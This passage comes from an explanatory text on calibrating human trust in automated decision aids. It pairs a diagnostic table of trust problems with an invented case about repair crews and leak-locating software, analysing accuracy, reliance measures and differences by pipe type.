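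| The system does better, but people think it does worse | Actual → perceived performance | Feedback on outcomes, a record for each kind of situation, a supervised trial |
| People think it performs well but do not trust it | Perceived performance → trust | Find the worry (privacy, the maker, who pays for a mistake) and deal with it, with an outside audit if people doubt the maker |
| People trust it but do not use it | Trust → intention → use | Less effort or cost, clearer liability, an option to adjust the result |
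| People follow it even when it is wrong | Trust or use is too high | An answer of their own first, displayed uncertainty, practice on failures |

More than one row can apply to the same system. If a system rarely fails, a deployer's own records will be too small for the first measurement, which has to come from a whole fleet's data and preferably from an outside evaluator.

#### A leak finder that the crews ignore

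In an invented case, a water company gives its repair crews software that uses sensors on the pipes to locate leaks. The crews have always found leaks by listening at the surface. They rarely follow the software when its answer differs from theirs, so managers are planning a campaign to build trust in it.

The company decides to measure first. On each of 200 jobs, the crew marks where it thinks the leak is, sees where the software places it, and then chooses where to dig. The crew has to keep digging until it finds the leak, so the company can eventually check both locations on every job.

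| Who had the right location | Metal pipes | Plastic pipes | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Only the software | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Only the crew | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Neither | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The software was right on 160 jobs, or 80%, and the crews were right on 120, or 60%. When the company asks the crews to estimate these figures, they underrate the software at 55% and overrate themselves at 75%.

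The company then looks at the jobs where only the crew or only the software was right. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when theirs is wrong and the AI's is right. The crews switched on 18 of 60 such jobs, or 30%. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. The crews did so on 17 of 20 such jobs, or 85%. The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because people who reject most advice will reject most bad advice too. Assuming the crews kept their answer whenever the software agreed with it, their first dig was in the right place on 100 + 18 + 17 = 135 jobs. Following the software every time would have put the first dig in the right place on 160.

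The crews' low estimate suggests that the main problem is the gap between the software's actual performance and their perception of it. The company should show the crews the record of the jobs they have just done, with their own guesses beside the software's. A slogan about trust or a lecture on how the sensors work would not correct the estimate.

The company should then measure again. If the crews now estimate the software's accuracy at about 80% but still dig where they like, something besides their estimate is keeping them from following it. Perhaps managers blame a crew leader for an empty hole dug at the software's location, but accept one dug where the leader chose by ear. In that case the company should change whom it holds responsible. It could also let crews move the software's location by a metre or two, much as Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust a forecast.

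#### When the distrust is correct

The 80% figure combines very different results for metal and plastic pipes. On metal, the software was right on 114 of 120 jobs and the crews on 66. On plastic, which carries sound badly, the software was right on 46 of 80 jobs and the crews on 54. A poster announcing that the software is right 80% of the time would be accurate, but it would encourage crews to follow the software on plastic pipes, where their doubts seem justified.

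If the crews followed the software on metal pipes and their own judgment on plastic ones, they would dig in the right place first on 114 + 54 = 168 jobs, more than either the software or the crews could get right alone. The company can therefore improve its results by raising the crews' trust in the software for metal pipes and leaving it low for plastic ones.

There is still little evidence on plastic pipes. On the 24 plastic jobs where only the crew or only the software was right, the crew was right 16 times and the software 8 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The company should record more jobs on plastic pipes before it makes a permanent rule.

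If the crews keep outperforming the software on plastic pipes, the developer has to improve it for those pipes or stop it from giving a location there, rather than rely on a display, trial or certificate. Until then, the company should not set the crews a target for how often they follow the software, because they could meet it only by digging in worse places. When a new version arrives, the crews' distrust may be out of date, so the company should show them its results on plastic pipes separately from the old version's.
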